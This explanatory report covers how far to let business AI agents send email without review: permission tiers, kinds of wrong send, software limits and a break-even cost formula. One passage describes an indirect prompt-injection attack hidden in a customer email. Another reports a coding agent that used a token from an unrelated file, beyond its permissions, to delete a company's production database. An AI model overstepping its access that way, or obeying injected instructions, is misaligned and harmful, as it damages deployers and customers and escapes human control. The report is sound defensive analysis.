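# Letting Business Software Agents Send Email on Their Own, and Who Pays for a Wrong Send

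## Permission tiers for business agents and what a wrong send is

A business agent is software, built on an AI model, that works for a company by operating other programs. It can look up an order, correct a customer record and email the customer. A company that installs one has to decide which of these actions the agent may only propose and which it may carry out alone. An email goes out under the company's name and can't be recalled once it reaches someone else's inbox. Even so, email is a tempting first task to let the agent do alone, because most customer replies are routine, they are numerous, and a mistake in any one seems to cost little.

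Researchers and companies use the word "agent" loosely. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's definition, "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", with one from Anthropic that stresses the model's control over its own steps and tools. A company setting permissions has to decide how much independence to grant, so independence is a poor test of what counts as an agent. A looser definition works better, in which an agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions through tools. A tool is a function the model can call, such as an order lookup or an email sender.

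### How an agent sends an email

The model in an agent only produces output, which other software has to act on. When a customer's message arrives, the company's software passes it to the model with instructions and a list of available tools. The model may return a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its fields, which for an email would be a recipient, a subject and a body. Ordinary code passes these to the mail system, which sends the message from the company's address. The code then reports the result to the model, which may make another call. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the tools, and the model never runs anything itself.

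A company enforces its permissions between the request and the send, while software can still hold the message. Programs get access to a Gmail mailbox through named permissions, and the one for drafting, gmail.compose, also allows sending. Google describes it as "Manage drafts and send emails." Nylas, which sells software for connecting applications to mailboxes, likewise lists it as the permission an application needs for drafts and as one that also works for sending. A company that wants a draft-only agent on Gmail therefore has to leave the send function out of the agent's tools and check that no other tool reaches it.

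### The three tiers

Suppose a customer writes that the coffee grinder she bought 24 days ago has stopped working and asks for her $89 back. The deployer, the business that uses the agent in its own name, gives refunds within 30 days of purchase. At every permission tier, the agent reads her message, finds the order and writes a reply agreeing to the refund.

In the recommend-only tier, the agent's reply appears as a suggestion on an employee's screen. The agent cannot send it. The employee copies the text into a mail program, makes any needed changes and sends it.

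In the approval tier, the agent prepares the complete message, including the recipient's address, and puts it in a queue. An employee approves, edits or rejects it, and the software sends it only after the employee releases it. Gmail's drafts suit this arrangement. According to Google's *Gmail API overview*, a draft is an unsent message whose contents a program can replace, and sending it deletes the draft and creates a sent message.

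In the autonomous tier, the agent's reply can reach the customer seconds after she writes, without an employee reading it first. The company sets limits beforehand. For example, it might let the agent agree to refunds only if they are under $100 and for orders the agent can find, and let it write only to the address on the order. If the grinder had cost $400, the enquiry would have gone to a person.

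Other schemes divide the scale at similar points. The middle three of the five levels in *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) are close to these tiers. At "draft", a human executes; at "prepare", a human approves the submission; and at "bounded execute", the agent carries out reversible or low-risk actions within a policy and a budget. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe the scheme they developed at ExxonMobil. At level A2, the agent gives advice and people do everything else. At A3, the agent acts, but each action must have human approval, be reversible, or come with some way to limit the damage. At A4, people set the goals and constraints in advance but don't approve individual steps.

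Both schemes rely on reversibility, and email is hard to reverse. Zheng and colleagues give a change committed to a source-code archive as an example of a reversible action, and a control command to a chemical process as an irreversible one. A company can send a correction after a bad email, but the recipient has already read the first message and may have acted on it. Sending without review is therefore justified only if the email is low-risk or the company can contain the damage afterwards.

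### What is left for the user to do

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role that remains for the user.

- An operator (level 1) plans and drives the work while the agent helps on request. The agent may suggest an action but does not execute it until the user approves.
- A collaborator (level 2) shares both planning and work with the agent, and can edit its output or take over at any time.
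- A consultant (level 3) supplies feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and may have no way of taking over directly.
- An approver (level 4) gets involved only when the agent is stuck, for want of a password for instance, or when a consequential action needs sign-off.
- An observer (level 5) can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

They run one research request through all five levels with the same model and tools to show that designers choose the level and that the agent's capability does not determine it.

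The email tiers match these roles only roughly, because Feng and colleagues describe a whole task and a tier governs one action, the send. Recommend-only sending fits the operator role, or the collaborator role if the employee and agent write the reply together. The approver role can fall in either of the other two tiers, because at level 4 the user can specify in advance which actions need approval. If that list includes every send, the agent is in the approval tier. If it includes only refunds above $100, most emails go out without the user reading them and the agent is in the autonomous tier, even though the user is still called an "approver". A manager who hears that a product comes with human approval should ask which actions require it.

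| Tier | Who sends | Nearest user role | Nearest ExxonMobil level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend-only | An employee | Operator or collaborator | A2 |
| Approval | The software, after a reviewer releases the message | Approver, with every send on the list | A3 |
| Autonomous | The software, with no prior review | Approver for exceptions only, or observer | A4, or A3 if the company can limit the damage |

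Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. When a customer's email triggers the agent, the user is arguably the customer, who approves nothing and cannot turn the agent off. The mapping works only if the deployer's employee is treated as the user instead.

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from agency, and this distinction is more useful to a deployer than the levels themselves. Autonomy is how far the agent works without the user. Agency, in their broad sense, is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and the agent's tools set its practical bounds. In their example, an agent that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. An email agent that sends one of five fixed templates to the address on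 the order could work entirely alone and still do little harm. One that can write anything to anyone and draw on the whole customer database is riskier, even if a reviewer checks its emails. A company worried about wrong sends can add review, but it can also remove tools, which takes no employee time per email.

Zheng and colleagues object that the five roles include no procedure for assessing what an agent can do or what would follow if it went wrong. Their own scheme scores capability separately and uses it to set the most an agent may be permitted to do. An organisation can still permit less, just as a firm may require a fully competent employee to get a signature. They add that an organisation should not permit more autonomy than it is prepared to be accountable for, which bears directly on who pays for a wrong send.

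They expect most applications to stay at A3 or below, but products already on sale allow more. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, including 13 platforms on which businesses build their own. They found that such agents, once deployed, often run at levels 3 to 5, where an event such as a new email triggers them and no person is involved while they work. HubSpot's Breeze agents show how a deployer can move from one tier to another. Approval is on by default, and the person who builds the agent configures which actions need it, but agents that start automatically can run in background workflows without it. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents and product demonstrations and ran no tests of their own, so their findings concern what the products permit. They do not report how many businesses have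 switched approval off.

### An older idea

Engineers were grading automation by level long before language models. Most later scales derive from the ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) included in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) adopt the five roles of Feng and colleagues, and trace them back to that scale, in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, a tool for scoring the risk of business agents.

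A single scale of automation hides the fact that a machine can take over some functions more than others. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) separated four such functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. The grinder enquiry can be divided the same way. In the approval tier, the agent does nearly all of the gathering and analysis and proposes the decision, and the company holds back only the last step. They also warned that automation changes human work as well as replacing it. An employee who used to write refund emails and now approves them has a new job, and whether people do that job well is an empirical question.

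### Kinds of wrong send

A wrong send is an email that goes to the wrong person, says something false or unauthorised, discloses something it should not, or should not have been sent at all. The grinder enquiry could go wrong in any of these ways, and in another that involves numbers.

- Wrong recipient: the reply goes to another customer with the same surname.
- False content: the reply gives the warranty as two years when it is one.
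- Unauthorised promise: the customer bought the grinder 50 days ago, outside the refund period, and the agent offers her the money anyway.
- Disclosure: the reply includes an internal note about her complaint history, or a line from somebody else's order.
- Unwanted message: the agent follows up with a special offer, although she has asked the company not to send her marketing.
- One error at volume: the returns document that the agent reads is out of date, so every refund email that week gives the wrong deadline.

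The classes of wrong send overlap. A refund confirmation sent to the wrong customer is usually also a disclosure, because it contains a name and a purchase. False content and unauthorised promises should still be treated separately, because a company can pay to honour a promise, but paying doesn't make a false statement about the length of a warranty true. An employee with an outdated returns document gets the deadline wrong only in their own replies, while an agent with the same document may get it wrong in every reply the company sends. Each of those emails looks reasonable on its own.

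### Who could bear the cost

The recipient often bears the loss from a wrong send first, by relying on a false deadline or having their details sent to a stranger. The loss may then pass to the deployer, whose name was on the message, and some of the blame within the deployer may fall on the reviewer who released it. The loss could also reach the vendor that sold the deployer the agent product, or the separate model developer from whom many vendors rent the model. An insurer may have agreed to cover one or more of these parties.

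Tracing a fault along this chain is hard. Staufer and colleagues call an agent built on a business platform a joint product of the platform and the business that configures it, and neither fully controls or can see what the other contributed. With Breeze, HubSpot supplies the platform, OpenAI the model, and the deployer the instructions and triggers. HubSpot can't anticipate every use, and the deployer can't inspect the model. If the agent promises a refund against policy, the cause could be a vague instruction or a weakness in the model, and the email may not show which.

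Nearly all of the 30 agents in the Index depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. A fault in one of these families could cause wrong sends at many unrelated companies in the same week, which is a problem for an insurer that counts on its customers' losses being independent.

### An invented company

Arguments about review tend to stay vague until someone puts a price on it. Suppose that an online retailer, invented for the purpose, has an agent that writes 10,000 customer emails a month. A reviewer takes 90 seconds over each draft, and an hour of the reviewer's time costs the company $40. One review then costs

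90 ÷ 3,600 × $40 = $1.

Reviewing every email takes 250 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time jobs, and costs $10,000. The 90 seconds per email allow for reading the draft and glancing at the order. A reviewer who checked every date and amount against the company's records would need longer, and one who skimmed would need much less. The $1 per email leaves out the price of the agent, which the company pays in every tier, and the effect of making customers wait for a reply.

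## Sorting emails by the harm a mistake would do

The invented retailer's agent could use the same email tool to confirm a meeting with a supplier and to offer a settlement to a customer who is threatening to sue. A second email fixes a wrong meeting time, but the customer may accept a settlement offer that is too high before anyone at the company notices. Because not all email is low-risk, the company has to decide which emails the agent may send alone.

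An email's apparent purpose is a poor guide to the harm a mistake in it would do. A meeting confirmation becomes a purchase if the agent adds a sentence accepting the supplier's price, so meeting confirmations are a safe class only if the agent can't add that sentence. The company should define each class so that ordinary code can do the sorting, because an agent that misreads an enquiry is likely to misfile the reply as well.

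### The sorting questions

Six questions do most of the work, and it makes sense to ask them in this order.

1. Can the company undo the effect? A correction repairs a wrong meeting time almost completely and a wrong settlement offer hardly at all.
2. Does the text commit the company? Refunds, prices, deadlines and admissions of fault all may.
3. Does it carry confidential data? A purchase history does, and so does an internal note about a complaint.
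4. Who receives it? A colleague who gets a misdirected email will probably send it back. A journalist or an opposing lawyer may keep it.
5. How many go out at once? An error that would be trivial in one email can be expensive in 6,000.
6. Can outsiders influence what the agent reads? If they can, they may be able to change the answers to all the other questions.

One bad answer should keep an email out of the autonomous tier, even if the other answers are good, unless the company can impose a limit that deals with the problem. For example, a short, polite reply to a single customer that promises nothing can still do harm if it contains somebody else's home address.

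The question about outsiders matters because a model receives both its instructions and the customer's message as text, and it can mistake one for the other. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read. A message to the retailer might ask about a delivery and also tell the agent, in white text on a white background, to send the last ten orders to another address. Any agent that answers customers reads text written by outsiders, so the company can't avoid the exposure, but it can limit what a successful attack achieves, for example by letting the agent write only to the address on the order.

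### Ten emails from the retailer

The retailer might sort its emails like this.

| Email | Tier | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation of a meeting with a supplier, from a fixed template | Autonomous | A second email repairs a wrong time |
| Delivery date, copied from the order record | Autonomous | The text is fixed and goes to the address on the order |
| Customer's complaint, forwarded to the warehouse team | Autonomous | The recipients are colleagues who can send it back |
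| $89 refund on an order placed 24 days ago | Autonomous | It commits the company, but for less than $100 and within policy |
| Answer on whether the warranty covers a burnt-out motor | Approval | The agent writes freely about the customer's rights |
| Copy of a customer's past orders, requested from a new address | Approval | The person asking may not be the customer |
| New returns deadline, sent to 6,000 customers | Approval | One error reaches everybody |
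| Rejection of a job applicant | Approval | Somebody's livelihood depends on the decision |
| Reply to a customer who says the grinder burned her hand | Recommend-only | Careless wording could read as an admission of fault |
| Settlement offer to that customer's lawyer | Recommend-only | The other side can accept it |

Of the emails in the autonomous group, the refund comes closest to needing a reviewer. It commits the company, which would normally be enough to require one. But the decision depends on the order's date, its price and the customer's address. Code can check all three against the order record before the email goes out, and the limit keeps the cost of a single mistaken refund under $100. Whether a reviewer would still recoup the $1 cost of each review depends on how often the agent is wrong.

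Approval may not help with the request for past orders. The reviewer sees an accurate list of purchases and a polite covering note, but neither shows whether the new address belongs to the customer. She also needs to see the result of an identity check. Alternatively, the retailer could let the agent send order histories without approval, but only to the address already on file.

Review is easiest to justify for the returns notice, even though each copy looks routine, because one person checks the text and the recipient list once for all 6,000 emails. If that takes an hour, it costs $40, or less than a cent per email.

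The approval tier would also have a person check the agent's email before it went to the customer with the burned hand. The recommend-only tier is safer, because a fault in the approval queue or a hurried click cannot send the draft. Copying the text out by hand is a nuisance, but the retailer should get very few such emails.

### Where published schemes disagree

Companies can base their tiers on published schemes. These schemes treat the $89 refund quite differently, though, mostly because they use different definitions of "reversible" and because some grade individual emails and others grade agents.

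*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, sorts actions into three tiers. The autonomous tier is for low-risk, reversible actions, the notify tier is for medium-risk actions that go ahead while an operator is told, and the approve tier is for anything high-risk or irreversible. Taken literally, this puts both the refund email and the meeting confirmation in the approve tier, since neither can be recalled. AWS can't quite intend this, because the same guidance warns that uniform oversight greatly slows routine work. A company that judges reversibility by the email's effect could let the agent confirm meetings alone and put the refund in the notify tier. For email, the notify tier is a form of autonomous sending, because the message may have arrived by the time the operator hears about it.

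Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, describe a public-sector system that reads incoming documents, decides which department should handle each one and emails it there with a summary. They rate that email as reversible because the recipients can correct a mistake. As the classifier became more accurate, the designers dropped human approval for most items and kept it for those where the classifier's confidence was low. Elsewhere, however, Safin and Balta give sending a formal notification as an example of a powerful, often irreversible capability.

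Their reasoning works for the complaint forwarded to the warehouse, because a colleague who receives the wrong complaint has every reason to pass it on. It works much less well for the refund, because a customer who receives $89 she wasn't owed has no reason to write back. Customers will correct errors that cost them money, but a company that relies on recipients to find its mistakes will pay for the errors in customers' favor.

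In the TrustX framework, Liu and colleagues score the whole agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people a failure could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in the highest of three risk tiers, so that averaging can't hide a serious risk. But public-facing harm and reach into third-party systems both score 3, so an agent that emails customers could easily land in the top tier whether it sends refunds or only delivery dates. Controls for that tier include outside validation and continuous monitoring, and the agent may need the board's approval before deployment. These controls may be sensible for the agent as a whole, but they don't determine whether a person should read a refund email before it is sent.

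The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them. In the framework's worked examples, an agent that uses outside tools is in the top tier, while one that executes purchases and payments is in the middle. The payments agent gets a 1 for "action authority", although the rubric reserves a 3 for full authority to execute transactions. Liu and colleagues call the scores illustrative and acknowledge that the scoring is subjective. A company that copied these scores could put lighter controls on payments than on database queries.

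The ExxonMobil scheme comes closest to the retailer's answer. At level A3, an agent may act without approval if the company has some other way to limit the damage, and a $100 ceiling is one such limit. Zheng and colleagues also describe two systems that the company deliberately keeps one level below what they can do. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It could run at A4, but a bad repair might corrupt other data downstream, so a person supervises it and approves consequential actions. The other could act under supervision but only advises oil-field engineers, because its conclusions often depend on an engineer's judgement and badly sized equipment is hard to replace once it is down a well.

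Part of Zheng and colleagues' case for letting the data-repair system act is that people can check its results against an independent record. That test belongs alongside the six questions. A company can check an $89 refund against the order record, but no record can show what it should say to a customer with a burned hand, even if the model gets better at writing apologies.

TrustX is suited to deciding whether to install an agent at all. AWS's tiers are better for sorting emails, provided the company judges whether it can repair a message's effects, even though it can't recall the message.

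### Limits that software enforces

A tier has no effect until software enforces it. The company can use several kinds of limit, and most emails in the autonomous tier need more than one.

- No send permission: the agent has no tool or credential that can send, as in the recommend-only tier.
- Recipient lists: the software accepts only certain addresses, such as the one on the order or those of named colleagues.
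- Fixed templates: the agent picks a template and fills in a date or an amount, but writes no text of its own.
- Value limits: the software refuses any refund of $100 or more, whatever the agent requests.
- Volume caps: the software stops after a set number of emails an hour or a day.
- Delayed sending: the software holds the message for a while, so that a person or another program can cancel it.

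Safin and Balta call a restriction on what a tool may do "fencing". The model can still make a forbidden request, but the tool's own code rejects it before anything happens outside the company and returns an error.

Suppose the retailer's refund tool accepts only an order number. Ordinary code looks up the order and checks that the customer's message came from the email address on it, that she bought the item within the last 30 days for less than $100, and that she hasn't already had a refund. If every check passes, the code fills in a template and sends it to that address. The agent chooses only whether to call the tool and which order to name, so it can't write to a stranger, invent an amount or add a sentence about the warranty.

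The agent may still misread a complaint about a late delivery as a refund request, or the order record may be wrong. A volume cap limits how often such an error can be repeated. If the tool stops after 50 refunds a day, it can give away at most just under $5,000 before somebody looks. The cap helps only if someone investigates when the agent reaches it, and it doesn't make any individual email more accurate.

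Delayed sending also requires a person or program to act during the delay. If nothing monitors a 30-minute hold, the same wrong email goes out half an hour later. The delay is more useful when combined with AWS's notify tier, because the operator then learns about the message while there is still time to cancel it.

An email can become out of date while it is held. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a system that authorises and queues a trading order, then cuts the agent's trading limit because of new evidence. A simple queue would still execute the old order. In Shajari's design, each authorisation carries a version number, and the software rejects the order if that number is out of date just before the trade. Shajari tested this only in a simulated trading setting, but the same problem can easily happen with email. If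 the retailer changes its returns deadline at noon, a reply that a reviewer approved at 11:30 and the software sends at 12:15 will give the old deadline. The software should therefore repeat its checks at the moment of sending.

Approval queues need a rule for drafts that nobody reviews. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the draft goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back on a safe default. For email, the safe default is usually to leave the draft unsent and alert someone, even though the customer waits longer. If the software instead sends the draft when time runs out, emails in the approval tier will go out unreviewed whenever the reviewers are too busy to get to them.

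### Why an instruction in the prompt is not a limit

It is much easier to write "never offer more than $100" in the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each task, than to enforce that limit in the email tool. The instruction probably reduces the number of bad offers. But the model can still request an email offering $400, and if the tool accepts the request, the customer gets the email.

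An incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, showed why this difference matters on 24 April 2026. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reported that a coding agent from Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and its backups with a single call to Railway, its cloud provider. PocketOS's customers couldn't find the bookings of people arriving to collect cars.

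Jer Crane, the company's founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a test environment when it ran into a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know that it could also delete data. Railway's API deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation.

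The agent had been given written rules against this sort of thing. Crane quotes one that forbade destructive commands in git, a program for tracking changes to code, unless the user asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, and written rules tend to cover only the cases that the people who wrote them had in mind. Crane emphasizes the agent's later statement that it had broken its rules, but this is weak evidence about the cause, since a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it describes what happened. His broader conclusion that "system prompts are advisory, not enforcing" doesn't depend on that statement.

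Crane had written that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. In Railway's post about the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit tokens to a single workspace or project, but conceded that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway also recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware confirmed in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Both sides still think the fix belongs in the software. Railway's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, and Railway announced the same delay for deletions requested by other programs in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026).

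A narrower token would have prevented the deletion whatever the model did, though one case can't show how often agents ignore their instructions. An email agent can fail in the same way if a company removes its send tool but leaves a mailbox password in a file the agent can read, or gives it Gmail's drafting permission, which also allows sending. Railway's remedy of delaying deletions is harder to apply to email, because the data stays on Railway's own machines, while a company loses control of an email once it is sent. The nearest equivalent is to delay sending.

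### Product defaults and Anthropic's review requirement

A vendor's default setting may require a person to approve every email, but the deployer has to find out when that setting applies. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, require approval by default but can run without it in background workflows. One demonstration isn't enough, because an agent that waits for permission when an employee is chatting with it might not wait when an incoming email triggers it at night. The simplest check is to trigger the agent both ways from a test mailbox and see whether a reply arrives before anyone approves it.

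For emails on some subjects, the model developer's terms can require human review before sending. Anthropic's current rules for using its Claude models take effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Be Nice To Claude* (2026), an article by the British law firm Marks & Clerk. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lists eleven high-risk areas, including legal and medical advice, credit, insurance, housing and employment. In these areas, a qualified person must meaningfully review the model's recommendation before anyone delivers it as advice to an individual who might rely on it, or uses it to carry out a decision. The reviewer must have the training or experience to judge the output, the authority to change it, and a licence where the law requires one. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved.

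Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* applied the high-risk requirements only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The requirements now apply to anyone who uses the company's products to make a high-risk recommendation.

The exceptions matter for email because the policy regulates recommendations, not sending. If the agent screens job applicants and proposes whom to reject, a qualified person has to review its proposals before the rejections go out. If a recruiter has already decided whom to reject, the agent is only carrying out that decision, and the policy doesn't require anyone to read the email. Some good news is also exempt. For example, an insurer's agent may pay a claim in full without review where the law allows it, but an offer of a reduced amount needs review.

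Anthropic's policy requires any agent that communicates directly with people outside the company using it to disclose that it is AI, at least at the start of a chat or in the product's interface. An email has neither, so it makes sense to put the disclosure in the message itself. Users are also responsible under the policy for making sure their agents' use of tools complies with it, but who pays for a wrong send depends on other contract terms and the law.

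The retailer's settlement offer probably falls under the legal heading if the agent also prepares an agreement for the customer to sign. The $89 refund falls under none of the eleven headings, so Anthropic's policy allows the retailer to send that email without a person reading it first.

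## Calculating when unreviewed sending is worth it

Whether the retailer saves money by letting its agent send the $89 refund email without review depends on what a review costs, how many mistakes it prevents and how much those mistakes cost. A short formula relates these quantities, but it is easy to use the wrong numbers in it. The arguments for and against autonomous sending help show which numbers matter.

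### The case for sending without review

At an error rate of 1%, the retailer's reviewer reads 99 correct drafts for every wrong one, and the company pays $10,000 a month for this review. Customers also wait longer, because a draft the agent writes at two in the morning stays in the approval queue until someone comes to work. Confirming routine replies takes 250 hours a month that staff could spend helping customers like the one with the burned hand.

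A company that keeps review still gets some of these savings, because the agent does the drafting. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba in which 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new customer service workers got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of each chat. Access to the assistant shortened the average chat by 1.1%, or less than six seconds, while using its suggestions shortened chats by an estimated 4.2%. Customers gave slightly better ratings but were no less likely to come back within three days with the same problem.

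Savings are larger in office email. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at 66 large firms. Workers who used it in more than half the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. The average saving across everyone with access was 1.3 hours. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), which covers the early rollout, found that people who used the tool weekly spent half an hour less reading email and answered as many conversations as their colleagues. However, both studies cover people handling their own inboxes, and the 66-firm trial had no access to the content of anyone's work, so its figures can't show whether the replies got better or worse.

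The retailer needs to know what it would gain by dropping the review itself. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. The paper's customer support system learns from logs of what human operators do, and a second model scores each important action and passes doubtful ones to an operator. In a week-long test with about 17,000 customers in each group, removing the mandatory human confirmation at the end of a case cut operators' time per customer from 187.66 to 150.13 seconds. The paper calls this a 25% reduction, but the two averages give 20%. Blind grading found no statistically significant change in how correctly cases were resolved. At the retailer's $40 an hour, the 37.5 seconds saved are worth about 42 cents per customer.

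It is less clear what this test shows about sending messages. When the system only made suggestions, operators accepted about 85 to 92% of its proposals to click a control, close a chat or transfer it, but only 51% of the messages it drafted. Some of those drafts were surely rejected as a matter of taste, since 37% of all rejections, not just those of messages, were due to operators' preferences or optional steps. The paper is also inconsistent about who approves messages in the automated stage. In its description of the system, the second model approves them, but its ethics statement requires a human to do so.

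Alibaba later let an agent hold whole conversations. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2024 trial with 647 workers, 302 of whom supervised an agent that handled standardised enquiries. Chats about these enquiries became 16.8% shorter, but customers rated them 0.412 points lower on a five-point scale. In the 3,874 chats that the agent finished without human help, the time fell by 64.6% and the rating by 0.858 points compared with similar chats handled by people. Customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent solved problems about as well as people did but that customers disliked how it communicated.

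So faster answers didn't make these customers happier. But the study compared the agent's replies with replies that people wrote, and a reviewer who only approves the agent's text might not have earned better ratings. Alibaba's workers could also take over in the middle of a chat, which nobody can do with an email that has already been sent. A person took over in 65% of the chats, but the agent dates from 2024, and a current one would probably need help less often.

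The same trial gives some support to the argument about attention. The supervising workers still handled the non-standard chats themselves, and they switched away from them less often. Those chats were 1.8% shorter and were rated 0.091 points higher. These improvements are small, but they apply to the 94% of chats that were non-standard. The effect on ratings across all chats was not statistically significant.

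### The case against

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) classes sending email as irreversible, along with deleting files and making purchases, and recommends explicit human confirmation before any of them. Under its escalation rule, an agent refers every irreversible action to a person, however confident it is. A company that followed this rule literally would have to hold even the meeting confirmation for approval, as it would under AWS's approve tier.

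Irreversible actions seem to be rare among agents in general, but they would be routine for the retailer's agents, which would send 10,000 messages a month to outside recipients. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on millions of interactions between people and agents, and most of the agents were writing software. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, only a tiny fraction of the actions in that study had irreversible consequences, such as messages sent to outside recipients.

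Most wrong sends do little harm, but a single email that gives a customer's address to somebody she is hiding from could do enough harm to outweigh years of savings on review. She would bear most of that harm, although she never agreed to unreviewed sending and gets none of the savings.

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) make the broadest objection in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. They examine how handing over more control affects values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. Mistakes cascade when an agent takes several steps without a check, and access to more systems gives an attacker more to steal. People are also more likely to trust a system's mistakes if it is usually right. The paper finds many foreseeable harms in full autonomy and no clear benefit, and concludes that nobody should build fully autonomous agents.

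Mitchell and colleagues, however, define a "fully autonomous" system as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. The retailer's refund tool accepts only an order number. An agent using it belongs at the third of their five levels, where the model chooses a tool and its inputs, or at most at the fourth, where it also decides what to do next. They judge semi-autonomous systems more favourably, so their conclusion doesn't rule out the refund email. Feng and colleagues think their own level 4, at which the user approves only consequential actions, is ideal for work with many low-stakes decisions.

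Their reasoning still partly applies here, because the risks they describe grow at every level, and one reason they give is that nobody oversees each action. Narrow permissions address this problem well when code checks the facts and fills in a template, but poorly for the warranty reply, where the agent can write only to the right customer but can still tell her something false about her rights.

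Many companies use a threshold to decide when an agent can act without review. In an article published by Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, Louise Barrere of the consultancy Accenture describes claims systems that let agents pay small reimbursements without approval but require a person to approve anything above a certain amount. The article doesn't include a method for choosing that amount.

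### The break-even loss

Let p be the error rate, meaning the share of drafts that would be wrong sends, and L the average loss from one wrong send. Without review, the expected cost per email is

pL.

With review, the company pays c for the reviewer's time and d for the delay. If r is the catch rate, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer stops, then a fraction 1 − r of them still go out. The expected cost per email is

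c + d + p(1 − r)L.

Sending without review is cheaper when pL is less than c + d + p(1 − r)L. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves

prL < c + d.

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. They are equal at the break-even loss, L = (c + d) ÷ (pr).

Suppose the retailer's agent gets 1% of its emails wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of those, each review costs $1 and the delay costs nothing. In a month, the reviewer reads 10,000 drafts for $10,000 and stops 60 of the 100 wrong ones. Preventing each wrong send therefore costs about $167, or $1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.6). This is the break-even loss, so review is worth paying for only if a wrong send would cost more.

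The $89 refund is below the break-even loss. If all 10,000 emails were refunds of that size, review would save 60 × $89, or $5,340, and cost nearly twice as much. But if a review took only the 37.5 seconds per customer that Borovkov and colleagues saved by removing confirmation, and caught as many errors, the break-even loss would fall to about $70 and the retailer should review the refunds.

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves a similar rule, under which an agent should ask for help instead of acting when the cost of asking is less than the chance of an error multiplied by the cost of a wrong action. This is the retailer's rule with a catch rate of 100% and the delay counted in the cost of asking. It would put the break-even loss at $100, which overstates the value of review when reviewers miss errors.

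The same paper proves that misjudging the agent's accuracy in either direction raises the expected cost, and that a larger misjudgement raises it more. For example, if the retailer believes the error rate is 0.5% when it is 1%, it will calculate a break-even loss of $333 and stop reviewing emails where an error costs $250. Reviewing those emails would have prevented $1.50 of loss for every $1 spent, so the mistake costs the retailer 50 cents an email.

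### What happens when the inputs change

Each row below changes one number and leaves the others as they were.

| Change | Break-even loss |
|---|---|
| None (p = 1%, r = 60%, c = $1, d = 0) | $167 |
| Error rate of 0.1% | $1,667 |
| Error rate of 5% | $33 |
| Catch rate of 90% | $111 |
| Catch rate of 20% | $500 |
| Review cost of 42 cents | $70 |
| Review cost of $3 | $500 |
| Delay cost of 50 cents | $250 |

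The error rate probably varies most, both between models and between kinds of email. An agent might get one refund in 1,000 wrong but one warranty answer in 20, so the retailer needs to test it on each kind of email separately.

Faster reviews tend to cost less and catch fewer errors. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on a draft costs about 17 cents and might catch 10% of the errors. Both numbers are a sixth of those for the careful review, so the break-even loss is still $167. But when a wrong send costs $1,000, the careful review saves an average of $5 per email after its own cost, while the quick one saves 83 cents. A company that speeds up its reviewers to save money may end up with a review that pays for itself but catches very few errors.

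The formula also assumes that a reviewer never makes a good email worse. Feng and colleagues point out that people can introduce errors when they don't understand complicated material. A reviewer might, for example, change a correct deadline to a wrong one, and the company should subtract such mistakes from the catch rate. Combining people with AI can also do harm in less obvious ways. Ni and colleagues found that access to the assistant lowered ratings by 0.283 points among the fifth of workers who had the best ratings before the trial. This is probably because these workers spent more time away in other chats, though the evidence is only suggestive.

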